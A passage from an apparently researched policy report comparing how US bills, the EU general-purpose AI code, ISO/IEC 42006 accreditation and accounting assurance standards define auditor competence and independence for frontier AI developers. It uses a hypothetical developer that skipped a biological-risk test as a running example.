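The clause the committee added was still the most specific wording on auditor competence in these American bills. It required the auditor to "employ or contract one or more individuals with expertise in corporate compliance" and to have at least one person with "technical expertise in the safety of foundation models".

A team of accountants and evaluators would have easily met this requirement. So would a large accounting firm that hired a single safety researcher for a few weeks, since the clause did not define expertise or give the technical expert any say over the conclusions. I would not read too much into this weakness, though, because a stricter test would have been hard to pass in 2025, when almost nobody had done this work.

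Under the clause, the auditor had to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol in the past year and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check. A would therefore have had to report that D's "industry-leading" promise was too unclear to check, instead of quietly interpreting it. The committee also hoped for auditors who could evaluate developers' methods for reducing risk, but its clause did not require them to do so.

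Auditors had to send the Attorney General a summary that would "fairly present, in all material respects" the outcome of the audit, wording close to what accountants use for company accounts. They could not knowingly include a material misrepresentation or omit a material fact. Any violation carried a penalty of up to $10,000, and the penalty provision did not require intent or recklessness. Auditor A might therefore have been penalized for a careless summary, but the maximum was 0.5% of its fee. A developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once could have faced a penalty of $10 million.

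The developer would have kept the full report, and the summary would have been exempt from public records requests. Investors and customers would have seen A's findings only if D chose to show them, so A would have had fewer readers who could sue.

The audits were due to start in 2030. The committee wanted to give what it called a nascent industry four years to grow, after people who commented on the working group's draft had questioned whether enough qualified auditors existed. But by 5 September the legislature had removed the audit requirement, along with much else, "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025). Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor.

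The outcome in New York was similar. The RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) announced. An amending bill with the same title, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, then repealed the new article and replaced it. The replacement has sections on transparency, reporting and rulemaking, but none on audits. A sentence in its statement of purpose, about developers "taking due care", matches one in SB 53 almost word for word.

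*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the act leaves outside assessment almost entirely up to the developer and should make it mandatory. A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would provide for a "third party verifier" of compliance.

### The EU code and its evaluators

The EU's text is a chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use it to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

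Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must evaluate a model before putting it on the market. Besides its own tests, it must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- have appropriate information security in place
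- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any

An evaluator of biological risk would thus need to know both biology and how to test a model. The code is more concrete about evaluation teams. It suggests a PhD or recognised publications, a published evaluation method that others use or have reviewed, or three years' work in a relevant field. These are only indications, and equivalent experience can replace several of them. The code also suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days.

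#### When a developer may go without

A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two situations. In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The new model must create no materially different danger and must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk, so a developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify.

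The other exemption applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Because the developer initially decides who is adequately qualified, it has an incentive to apply the qualifications strictly. Suppose three groups answer D's call and D concludes that none of them knows enough about biological weapons. Rejecting all three makes it easier for D to release the model with no outside evaluation. SB 1047, by contrast, made no exception for a developer that could not find an auditor, so a shortage of auditors could have put D in breach of the law.

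The check on D's judgment is a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. D must use the qualification criteria to explain its choice of evaluator or, if it used no evaluator, justify the exemption. The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, though D can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore learn of a poor choice only after release. The chairs of the drafting group warned that the office had too few staff and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

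The code has separate rules for evaluators who study a model after its release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access and publish the selection criteria, which each developer writes itself. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators over their findings, but evaluators can lose this protection if they break certain rules, for example by deliberately and unlawfully accessing users' confidential data. The code does not penalize evaluators for poor work, because it binds only the companies that sign it.

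#### How the wording changed

The first draft, from November 2024, was much vaguer. It called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for instance by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final code replaced "appropriate" with the three conditions.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was open for comment until 30 March 2025. During the drafting, the think tank interface proposed making third-party assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor. Some industry lobbyists wanted the code merely to encourage outside assessment, and only where a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available.

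The final text is closer to interface's position, and its 20 business days equal four working weeks. But interface had also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, which would have stopped developers from deciding who was competent. The code has no such scheme.

#### Evaluators are not governance auditors

The code's three conditions suit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, but they do not require any experience reading board minutes, or any skill in checking whether a company kept its promises or who approved a release.

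The EU code mentions governance auditors but sets no qualifications for them. Signatories must assign responsibility for assurance, meaning a check on whether their risk management is adequate, and the code mentions "third-party auditors", if available, as one possible source. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. An adequacy assessment and a compliance audit would answer these questions, but the code lets developers answer both themselves.

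Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts must meet the Article 68 criteria for the Act's scientific panel, which include expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. D would not choose the experts, which removes the main threat to their independence. But Article 92 gives them access to the model, including its source code, and they too are evaluators by training.

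### The wording compared

The table omits New York's early version, whose audit duty did not survive until the vote.

| Text | Who must be competent | In what | Who judges | Consequence for a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | The third-party auditor | "Best practices for auditors", plus later state rules | The developer when it hires, with state rules due by 2027 | Civil penalty if intentional or reckless, up to $10 million for related violations |
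| RAISE Act (as passed and as amended) | No one, as there is no audit duty | Not applicable | Not applicable | None |
| SB 53 (July 2025 draft) | People the auditor employs or contracts | Corporate compliance and the technical safety of foundation models | The developer and the auditor, with enforcement by the Attorney General | Civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| EU code (July 2025) | The external model evaluator | The specific risk, model evaluation and information security | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | None under the code |

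## Accrediting the certifiers: ISO/IEC 42006, 2023–2026

The EU code has no accreditation scheme for people who evaluate models, but one already exists for firms that audit how companies manage AI. It relies on three international technical standards from ISO and IEC. Developers follow ISO/IEC 42001, and certification bodies audit them against it. Accreditation bodies use the other two standards to judge whether the certification bodies are competent and impartial.

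### The chain of trust

Suppose Developer D wants to show its customers that it manages AI responsibly. It sets up an AI management system designed to meet ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can do the same, including a bank that uses a chatbot.

D then hires Auditor A, which in this version of the example is a certification body. NABCB, India's national accreditation body, lists the rules for A's audit in a checklist titled *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 1, A studies how D designed the system and whether D is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, A checks that the system works in practice and that D follows its own policies and procedures. If A issues a certificate, it returns for a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years and does a new full audit in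 the third.

A certifier must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a 2015 standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. It covers competence, impartiality, confidentiality, complaints and the means to pay for liabilities. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) justifies them by citing AI's challenges in "ethics, data quality, risk, and transparency".

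A national accreditation body checks that certifiers follow ISO/IEC 42006. In the United States this is usually ANAB, whose *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements. The British equivalent, UKAS, also observes certifiers' audits, and in September 2025 it was doing so in the UK, the United States, China and India.

The accreditors also had to learn the subject. BMTA's *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024) reports that UKAS had already received six applications for its pilot while it was still deciding what its own assessors needed to know. UKAS later set up a technical advisory committee and hired specialists under contract.

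Accreditation in one country normally counts in others because accreditors sign an arrangement to recognise each other's work. According to TRECCERT, which certifies individuals, Global Accreditation Cooperation has run this arrangement since January 2026, when it took over from two organisations, one for certifiers and one for laboratories. In principle, a certifier needs only one accreditation to serve clients around the world.

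A certification body can issue certificates without accreditation. In 2025, UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* asked applicants how many non-accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates they had already issued, and in which countries. A customer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website therefore needs to find out who issued the certificate and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer.

### What auditors must know

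ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for each auditor, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) reproduces. An auditor must have:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- supervised experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits, gained in the past five years

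Auditors must also keep their knowledge up to date. A lead auditor needs further experience, including audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had conducted that many when the standard came out, so for up to two years after 2025 the supervisor can qualify with three information-security audits instead.

These minimums suit an experienced IT auditor who has moved into AI, but they would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best. A researcher who had spent five years testing models for dangerous capabilities, but had never audited a management system, could join an audit team only as a technical expert. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, technical experts may advise the team but not act as auditors, and an auditor must accompany them.

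ISO/IEC 42006 also makes it harder to combine accountants, certifiers and evaluators in the way many proposals for frontier audits suggest, because it bans certifiers from outsourcing any certification work to another organisation. A certifier could not subcontract the technical part of the audit to a group such as METR, although it could hire a METR researcher under an individual contract.

The required knowledge differs between the people who plan an audit, those who carry it out and those who review it.

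| Knowledge | Planning: choosing the team and the audit time | Auditing | Reviewing the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal obligations that apply to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI concepts and terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk and impact assessment | No | Yes, across the team | Yes |
| Machine learning and other AI methods | No | Yes, across the team | Yes |
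| The client's business sector | General terms, technologies and risks | Yes, in more depth | Yes, in more depth |

The planner decides what expertise the audit needs. If D builds models that might help someone make a biological weapon, the planner has to recognise that the team needs someone who understands biological risk. Yet planners are the only group in the table who need no knowledge of risk assessment or machine learning.

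Someone who did not take part in the audit must make the final decision on a certificate. This person does not need the auditors' experience of AI or auditing if another employee with the full qualifications has reviewed the audit report. The separation should help if the audit team has grown too friendly with the audited company's staff. It is less useful against a technical mistake, which the decision-maker may be unable to spot.

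### How long an audit takes

Certifiers calculate audit time starting from the number of people whose work falls within the AI management system. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the American certifier Sensiba, gives the resulting times for organisations with up to 175 such people.

Suppose D has 110 people who work on AI full time and 80 who spend half their time on it. Sensiba counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time post, so D's headcount is 110 + (80 × 0.5) = 150, which falls in the band from 126 to 175 people. If D is only an AI producer, a company that takes AI systems from design to deployment, the audit should take 13 auditor-days. If D has several roles, such as also using AI in its own operations, the audit should take 17.5 auditor-days, or just under six working days each for three auditors.

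A certifier may have to adjust this figure, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to consider the client's complexity, its sites, the results of earlier audits and the risks of its products. Auditors may also need extra time to check that each nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) has been corrected. Even so, headcount is a strange starting point for catastrophic risk, since a ten-person AI producer starts with five auditor-days whether it makes a chess program or a model that could help design a pathogen.

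Audit time also grows much more slowly than the organisation. Ten people with several roles get 6.5 auditor-days, about two-thirds of a day each, while 175 people get 17.5, a tenth of a day each. Large frontier developers employ far more than 175 people. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, which cover a much narrower subject than a company's whole management system.

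### Impartiality

ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems. If someone with ties to the certifier has advised a client, or the certifier has carried out the client's internal audits, the usual remedy is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban to cover advice on AI, information security, data protection and risk management. A certifier could not help a developer write the risk-management part of its frontier AI framework and then certify the management system that contains it.

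The AI standard also bars certifiers from carrying out a client's internal audits under another name, such as "inspection" or "assessment". They may point out where a client could improve, but may not recommend a specific solution. For example, A could tell D that D had approved a release without a test report, but could not design D's new approval procedure.

The rules are weaker on fees. The developer still chooses and pays the certifier, and can object to individual members of the audit team for a valid reason. The certifier must examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not affect its judgment, but the rules set no limit on how much of that income may come from one client.

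A developer can withhold information from its auditor. Before the audit, the auditor must ask whether any relevant records, source code or data are too sensitive to share. If the auditor concludes that it cannot properly audit the AI management system without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the developer arranges access. This is better than only noting the gap in the report, because a developer that refuses access gets no certificate. But the auditor decides how much access is enough, and it has a financial interest in going ahead.

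### Who is accredited, and who is certified

At least eight certification bodies had announced accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by late 2026. The British firm BSI was early, announcing its accreditation by the Dutch body RvA in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). This was seven months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so RvA must have judged BSI's competence in AI by other criteria. BSI then gained accreditation from UKAS in November 2025 (BSI, 2025) and from ANAB in March 2026. BSI (2026) says the American accreditation will give the US market confidence in its certificates. BSI would have had less reason to obtain three accreditations if mutual recognition were enough for customers.

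UKAS has also accredited LRQA and ISOQAR; Manufacturing Chemist reported the ISOQAR accreditation in *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). ANAB's other accredited certifiers include DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026), ControlCase (August 2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and Sensiba.

The real total is probably higher. In September 2025 UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation, including Schellman, which Desai heads, and said that 12 more were applying. UKAS has since finished its pilot and still takes applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Accreditors have also begun to recognise credentials for individuals. PECB (2026) announced in August that UKAS had accredited its certification of ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors.

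The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI both list ISO/IEC 42001 among their credentials. Anthropic does so on a page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its developer interface. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry group's public register, dates from 21 October 2025. Neither page names the certifier or gives the certificate's exact scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to disclose the scope of a client's certificate to anyone who asks, but the person asking must first find out who the certifier is. Anthropic invites readers to request copies of its compliance documents through an online portal.

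OpenAI describes a broader scope, covering its "consumer and business AI products and models". It lists this certification under "Our accreditations", although certification and accreditation are different.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 covering four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. A certificate for four cloud services reveals little about how Amazon trains its own models or decides whether they are safe to release.

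Scope is especially important for models that a developer uses only internally. In California, a large developer's framework must cover these models, but a certificate for commercial products may not. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the client's chosen scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, but whether that includes an unreleased model depends on what the developer and the certifier count as the system.

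### What a certificate shows about catastrophic risk

The competence clauses in ISO/IEC 42006 mention neither tests for dangerous capabilities nor the security of model weights. The closest requirement is that the audit team know about risk assessment and, "if applicable", information and data security. For security, the clauses refer to ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard that was not written to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a frontier model. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to faults in the management system. This ability would be useful after an accident at D, but it does not require the team to understand weapons or cyberattacks.

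A certifier must set extra criteria for each client's "technical area", so A could decide that auditing D required a specialist in biological risk. But the standard's examples of technical areas are image recognition, language processing, fraud detection, automated vehicles and healthcare. An accreditor that followed them closely might accept a team that understood language models but had never seen a dangerous-capability test.

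The certificate also sets no maximum level of risk. A has to check that D has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for and achieved the objectives it set for the system. This takes some judgment about adequacy, so it is more than a check of the files. But if D's risk assessment wrongly concludes that its model offers little help to a would-be attacker, a team without the relevant expertise will probably accept that conclusion and find the controls sufficient.

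A certification audit might well catch D's missing biological-weapons test, since stage 2 includes checking that D follows its own procedures. But the certified system would have to include the framework, and A's sample would have to include the release. A would then classify the omission as a major or minor nonconformity. D would have to correct a major one before it got its certificate. For a minor one, D would need only an acceptable plan to correct it, so D could hold a valid certificate while the known fault remained.

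The public would probably not learn of the fault either way. A must keep its findings confidential unless D consents or the law requires disclosure. If A found an immediate and serious danger during the audit, ISO/IEC 17021-1 would require the lead auditor to tell D and, if possible, A's own management. The standard does not mention telling a regulator or the people at risk. Outsiders can ask whether D's certificate is valid or suspended, but they will often learn nothing more.

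Some publicity for certification promises more than this. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", which readers could easily take to include the framework for catastrophic risks. When UKAS announced its first accreditation, it wrote that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations govern AI, "ensuring that systems are safe". By contrast, ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids clients from implying that the certifier has approved a product, and notes that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

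Accreditors and certifiers reasonably reply that other kinds of assurance need a well-run organisation to build on. Matt Gantley, the chief executive of UKAS, describes its programme as "laying the foundations for trust in AI". D's missing test supports this view. Better evaluators would not have prevented the omission, but a management system that blocked any release without a test report might have. An organisation that cannot keep track of its approvals is also unlikely to carry out a more sophisticated safety plan reliably.

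The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows a management system certificate to form part of a product certification scheme. Such a scheme could require dangerous-capability tests and set limits on the results, but someone would have to write those tests and limits for frontier models. The accreditor, whether an existing one or a new body for frontier AI, would need assessors who could tell whether a certifier had applied them properly.

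## Why accounting firms have been slow to sign opinions on AI

An ISO certificate covers how a developer manages AI in general. An accountant's opinion could cover a narrower question, such as whether Developer D kept the promises in its framework last year. Accountants already sign opinions on subjects outside company accounts, such as cybersecurity and data privacy. But their professional standards set conditions for accepting such work, and frontier AI frameworks tend to meet them only in part.

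*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the board that writes international auditing standards (the IAASB), sets the international rules for assurance on everything except historical financial information. American accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), whose sections carry the prefix AT-C. The two sets of rules have much in common because, according to the Journal of Accountancy, ISAE 3000 is the foundation for the AT-C sections on common concepts (105), examinations (205) and reviews (210).

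The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that accountants combine sections of the American attestation standards. They apply AT-C 105 to every attestation engagement, then add a section for the level of service, such as AT-C 205, and another for the subject if one exists. There is a section for compliance, AT-C 315, but none for AI.

### Before accepting the work

Suppose D asks Auditor A, in this version an accounting firm, for an opinion on whether it complied with its framework. A must have no reason to doubt its own independence, and must be satisfied that its team as a whole is competent. Under ISAE 3000, A must also establish that:

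- D, A and the intended readers have suitable roles
- the subject is identifiable, and A can measure it consistently
- the criteria, meaning the benchmarks for measuring it, are suitable and available to the readers
- A can expect to get the evidence it needs
- A will give its conclusion in a written report
- the work has a rational purpose

Several of these conditions are easy to meet. D publishes its framework, so readers can see the criteria, and D is plainly responsible for its own releases.

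Evidence is harder to obtain because, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. If A expected the restrictions in D's terms to prevent it from reaching a conclusion, A would have to turn the work down. The work might also lack a rational purpose, because D wrote its framework alone. Under the guidance in ISAE 3000, accountants should consider who chose the criteria and how much room for bias they leave, and a rational purpose is more likely if the readers helped choose them.

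If a condition required by ISAE 3000 is missing and the developer will not fix it, the accountant must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. Even then, the accountant could not claim to have followed ISAE 3000. This exception would probably not help a developer find an accountant, because a law that requires developers to hire an auditor does not require any particular accountant to take the job.

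An evaluator that isn't an accounting firm, such as METR, could also use the standard, provided its ethics and quality-control rules were at least as demanding as the accountants' own. It would need to be careful about calling its work "assurance", however. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes accounting software, told the Journal of Accountancy that the term is often regulated. Caseware calls its own product an "evaluation report".

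### How sure the auditor must be

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants offer. The auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the developer "complied, in all material respects", with its framework. In the United States, this is called an examination.

In a limited assurance engagement, which Americans call a review, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. It concludes only that it found nothing that led it to believe the developer had failed to comply. The work must still raise readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount.

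The level of assurance affects how A would look for D's missing test. For reasonable assurance, A would have to understand the controls behind D's statement of compliance. If it planned to rely on the rule that nobody approves a release without a test report, it would have to check that the rule worked in practice. For limited assurance, A could do much less, but if it came across an approval with no test report, it would have to investigate until it could confirm or dismiss the problem.

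A firm cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because it failed to find enough evidence for an opinion. It also cannot give limited assurance on a promise that is too vague to measure, since the requirement for suitable criteria is the same at both levels.

An engagement can also be assertion-based or direct. In an assertion-based engagement, D first assesses its own conduct and usually puts the result in a statement, such as "we complied with our framework in 2027". D needs a reasonable basis for the statement that doesn't depend on A's work. A then checks the statement. In a direct engagement, A measures D's conduct itself and reports the result.

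AT-C 206, which covers direct examinations, does not apply to subjects that have their own section. If an audit of D's framework falls under AT-C 315, the section on compliance, D would therefore have to make the assertion. That would be useful because someone at D would have to review the company's releases before signing and might find the missing test before A did.

Either way, A must decide whether a failure is material. The AICPA (2025), in a letter to the White House, describes materiality as qualitative as well as quantitative. If D tested nine models out of ten, it complied 90% of the time, but a missing test of whether a model helps with biological weapons is still hard to dismiss as immaterial. An auditor that knew of the omission could not comfortably have signed the statement that A signed.

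### The five marks of suitable criteria

Criteria are suitable under ISAE 3000 if they have five characteristics:

- **Relevance:** they produce information that helps the intended readers make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners, in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results.
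- **Neutrality:** they produce information that is free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the readers can understand the result.

The AICPA lists only four characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity corresponds roughly to neutrality in ISAE 3000 and measurability to reliability, while the AICPA has no separate entry for understandability. The accountant judges how much weight to give each characteristic in a particular case, but ISAE 3000 does not accept "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria.

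Unless something suggests otherwise, accountants can presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them or a recognised body of experts issued them through an open process. They cannot presume this of criteria that a client wrote for itself. California requires large developers to publish a framework and keep to it, but the developer chooses most of the wording, so it is hard to argue that the law prescribes the criteria.

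The AICPA suggests that accountants look to the well-known AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but they must first evaluate whether it can serve as suitable criteria. Richard Jackson, who leads EY's work on assurance for AI, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors consult such frameworks but have to supplement them. For example, he said, AI that books a holiday and AI that performs heart surgery call for very different tolerances.

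### Testing D's two promises

The table applies the five marks to D's promised biological-weapons test, its promise of "industry-leading" security, and a rewritten security promise, described below.

| Mark | Test before release | "Industry-leading" security | Rewritten security promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes | Passes as a subject, but the result would help nobody decide much | Passes |
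| Completeness | Passes if the opinion covers only whether D ran the test | Fails, as it lists no measures | Doubtful, as it covers only some routes to theft |
| Reliability | Passes if D names the test and defines "new" and "release" | Fails, as auditors would choose different comparisons | Passes |
| Neutrality | Passes if D did not pick an unusually easy test | Fails, as D gains from a flattering comparison | Passes if D did not pick measures that flatter it |
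| Understandability | Passes if readers will not take "tested" to mean "safe" | Fails, as readers will understand it differently | Passes |

To make the test promise more precise, D would have to say whether an updated version of an old model is "new", whether use by its own staff counts as "release", and which test it means, since otherwise ten quiz questions about viruses could count. If D named a particular test and the model version to run it on, two auditors with the same files should reach the same answer.

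Readers also care about how the model scored and what D did next. An opinion that "D ran the named test before every release" would cover neither, but it would not mislead anyone as long as A kept to that wording. An opinion that "D managed biological risk" would need much fuller criteria.

The security promise fails for a more basic reason, which is that it doesn't define "leading". One auditor might compare D with other AI developers and another with banks, and both could defend their choice. Even if "leading" meant "better than every other frontier developer", the promise would also fail the condition on evidence, because A would have to inspect the confidential security arrangements of D's competitors, who have no reason to allow it.

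D could fix this by promising, for example, that no employee can copy a model's full weights without approval from two named managers, and that D logs every copy. It could also promise that an outside team will try to steal the weights twice a year, and that D will fix every critical weakness within 30 days. A could then check the approvals against the log, read the outside team's reports and, once D had defined "critical", count the days each fix took.

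The new promise is also narrower. D could keep it and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service that bribed both managers. D would also be tempted to choose numbers it already meets. A standard published by independent security specialists would be more neutral than anything D wrote for itself, and accountants could presume it was suitable if the specialists had followed an open process. A should not draft the new wording for D, because it would then be reviewing its own work, which the accountants' international code of ethics lists as a threat to independence.

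A could also leave out the security promise. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can give an opinion on only the part of a subject that has suitable criteria, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. The accountant should consider whether the omitted part is what readers most need to know. The standard's example is a company that wants a report on its successful environmental programmes but not on larger ones that went badly. An opinion that covered D's tests but not the security of its weights could be criticised for the same kind of omission.

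If A noticed the vague wording only after accepting the work, it would have to consider withdrawing. If it stayed, it could not give a clean opinion and would have to qualify its conclusion, give an adverse one, or decline to give any.

### What A could provide instead of an opinion

In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, an accounting firm carries out a fixed list of steps and reports what it found, without drawing a conclusion. For example, the firm might get the names of all ten models that a developer released during the year and ask for the test report on each. It would then write that it had received reports for nine of the models but not the tenth.

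That would have exposed D's omission, which an audit of only three releases would probably have missed. But the result depends on which releases are on the list, and if D wanted only three on it, A would look at only three. Readers would also have to decide for themselves how much a missing report matters.

This work is not assurance under ISAE 3000. In the United States, however, it counts as one of the three types of attestation engagement, alongside examinations and reviews, according to CAMICO, which insures accountants. An American developer could therefore truthfully advertise an "attestation report" that contains no opinion.

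Advisory work is even further from an opinion. A might read a draft of D's framework, point out that nobody could audit a claim like "industry-leading", and suggest improvements. D would benefit, but outsiders would get nothing to rely on, and A might have disqualified itself from auditing the finished framework.

| Type of work | What A might write about D's tests | Who draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
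| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, D did not run the test before every release" | A |
| Limited assurance | "We found one release without a test, so D's statement is wrong" | A, after less work |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We asked for ten reports and received nine" | The reader |
| Advisory work | "D should block releases that have no test report" | D |

### Borrowing expertise

An accounting firm does not need its own virologists to take on this work, because ISAE 3000 allows it to use an outside expert, either an individual or an organisation. The firm could therefore engage METR as a body to examine D's test reports, which a certifier could not do under ISO/IEC 42006.

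The partner who signs the opinion remains responsible for it even when the firm uses an expert. That partner must have extensive training in assurance and know enough about the subject to accept that responsibility. The firm must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and understand the field well enough to judge whether the expert's work is adequate. If the expert is from outside the firm, the firm must also ask them about any interests or relationships that might cause bias.

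This seems manageable for a compliance audit. An evaluator could look at the files from D's releases and explain which contain a serious test and which contain a token one, and a partner could follow the explanation. In an adequacy assessment, the partner would have to judge whether the expert was right about how much a model helps someone to grow and spread a pathogen, which few accountants could do honestly.

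The AICPA points out that accountants have long worked with specialists, such as actuaries in financial audits and security experts in examinations of computer systems. But an accountant can judge an actuary's work more easily than the work of someone who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, because actuaries have professional exams and settled methods and these testers do not.

Many evaluators would also find the question about interests and relationships awkward, because they depend on developers. A would have to ask METR about its dealings with D, and then decide from the answers whether METR was objective enough.

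### What the large firms sell

The big firms do take on AI work. PwC launched "Assurance for AI" in June 2025 and called it the first service of its kind (PwC, 2025). It offers "independent assurance and other related services" over AI systems, a phrase that could cover both signed opinions and work that produces no opinion.

KPMG followed in September 2025 with services that aim to help companies use generative AI and agents responsibly (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). Accounting Today's *Tech news* lists risk assessments of models, tests of controls and hands-on testing of AI systems. These are methods rather than types of report, so KPMG could use the same test of a control to support an opinion for the public or a private memo to the client's managers.

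EY has taken a more incremental approach. Jackson told the Journal of Accountancy that the firm was updating existing products, such as System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, and working on attestation services for each stage of an AI system's life.

SOC reports are the closest thing accounting firms have to a standard product. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over the systems that process its customers' data. The opinion can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A SOC 3 report covers the same subjects but is for general use. A frontier developer can get a clean SOC 2 report, and its business customers may well insist on one. But such a report on D might not cover the weights of an unreleased model, and it would not usually cover D's biological-weapons test.

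Much of the market for AI assurance consists of companies that use AI built by others. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of public companies, describes AI assurance as addressing "a company's use of AI". Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, told the Journal of Accountancy that work for developers would probably concern how a system functions, while work for companies that deploy AI might concern governance. A governance audit of a frontier developer fits neither description well.

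Announcements like these show what firms want to sell but don't establish which opinions they have signed. A lack of published opinions on a developer's framework would not prove that none exist, because a firm can restrict a report to named readers.

Some accounting firms have chosen certification instead. In July 2026, Aprio gained accreditation to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (O'Bannon 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). Certification avoids the problem of criteria, because the standard already exists and is the same for every client. However, Aprio's certificates share the standard's limits for catastrophic risk.

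### The AICPA's work on criteria

In July 2025 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published a joint paper on accountants and AI. According to NYSSCPA (2025), New York's society of accountants, the paper concluded that accountants should help develop the criteria for AI assurance. The two professional bodies thus acknowledged that the criteria were unfinished.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed changes to the Trust Services Criteria, which accountants use in SOC 2 examinations, and asked for comments by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it published a draft on how companies should describe their systems (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Before the drafts came out, KPMG expected the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

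Better SOC 2 criteria could help with D's security promise, since D could replace "industry-leading" with a commitment to meet them. They are less likely to help with dangerous-capability tests, which have little to do with how a company handles its customers' data.

Another AICPA publication from October 2026 is a practice aid on how AI affects audits of financial statements, whether the client or the auditor uses the AI (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The aid would help A audit D's accounts but not D's framework.

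#### The joint offering with AIUC

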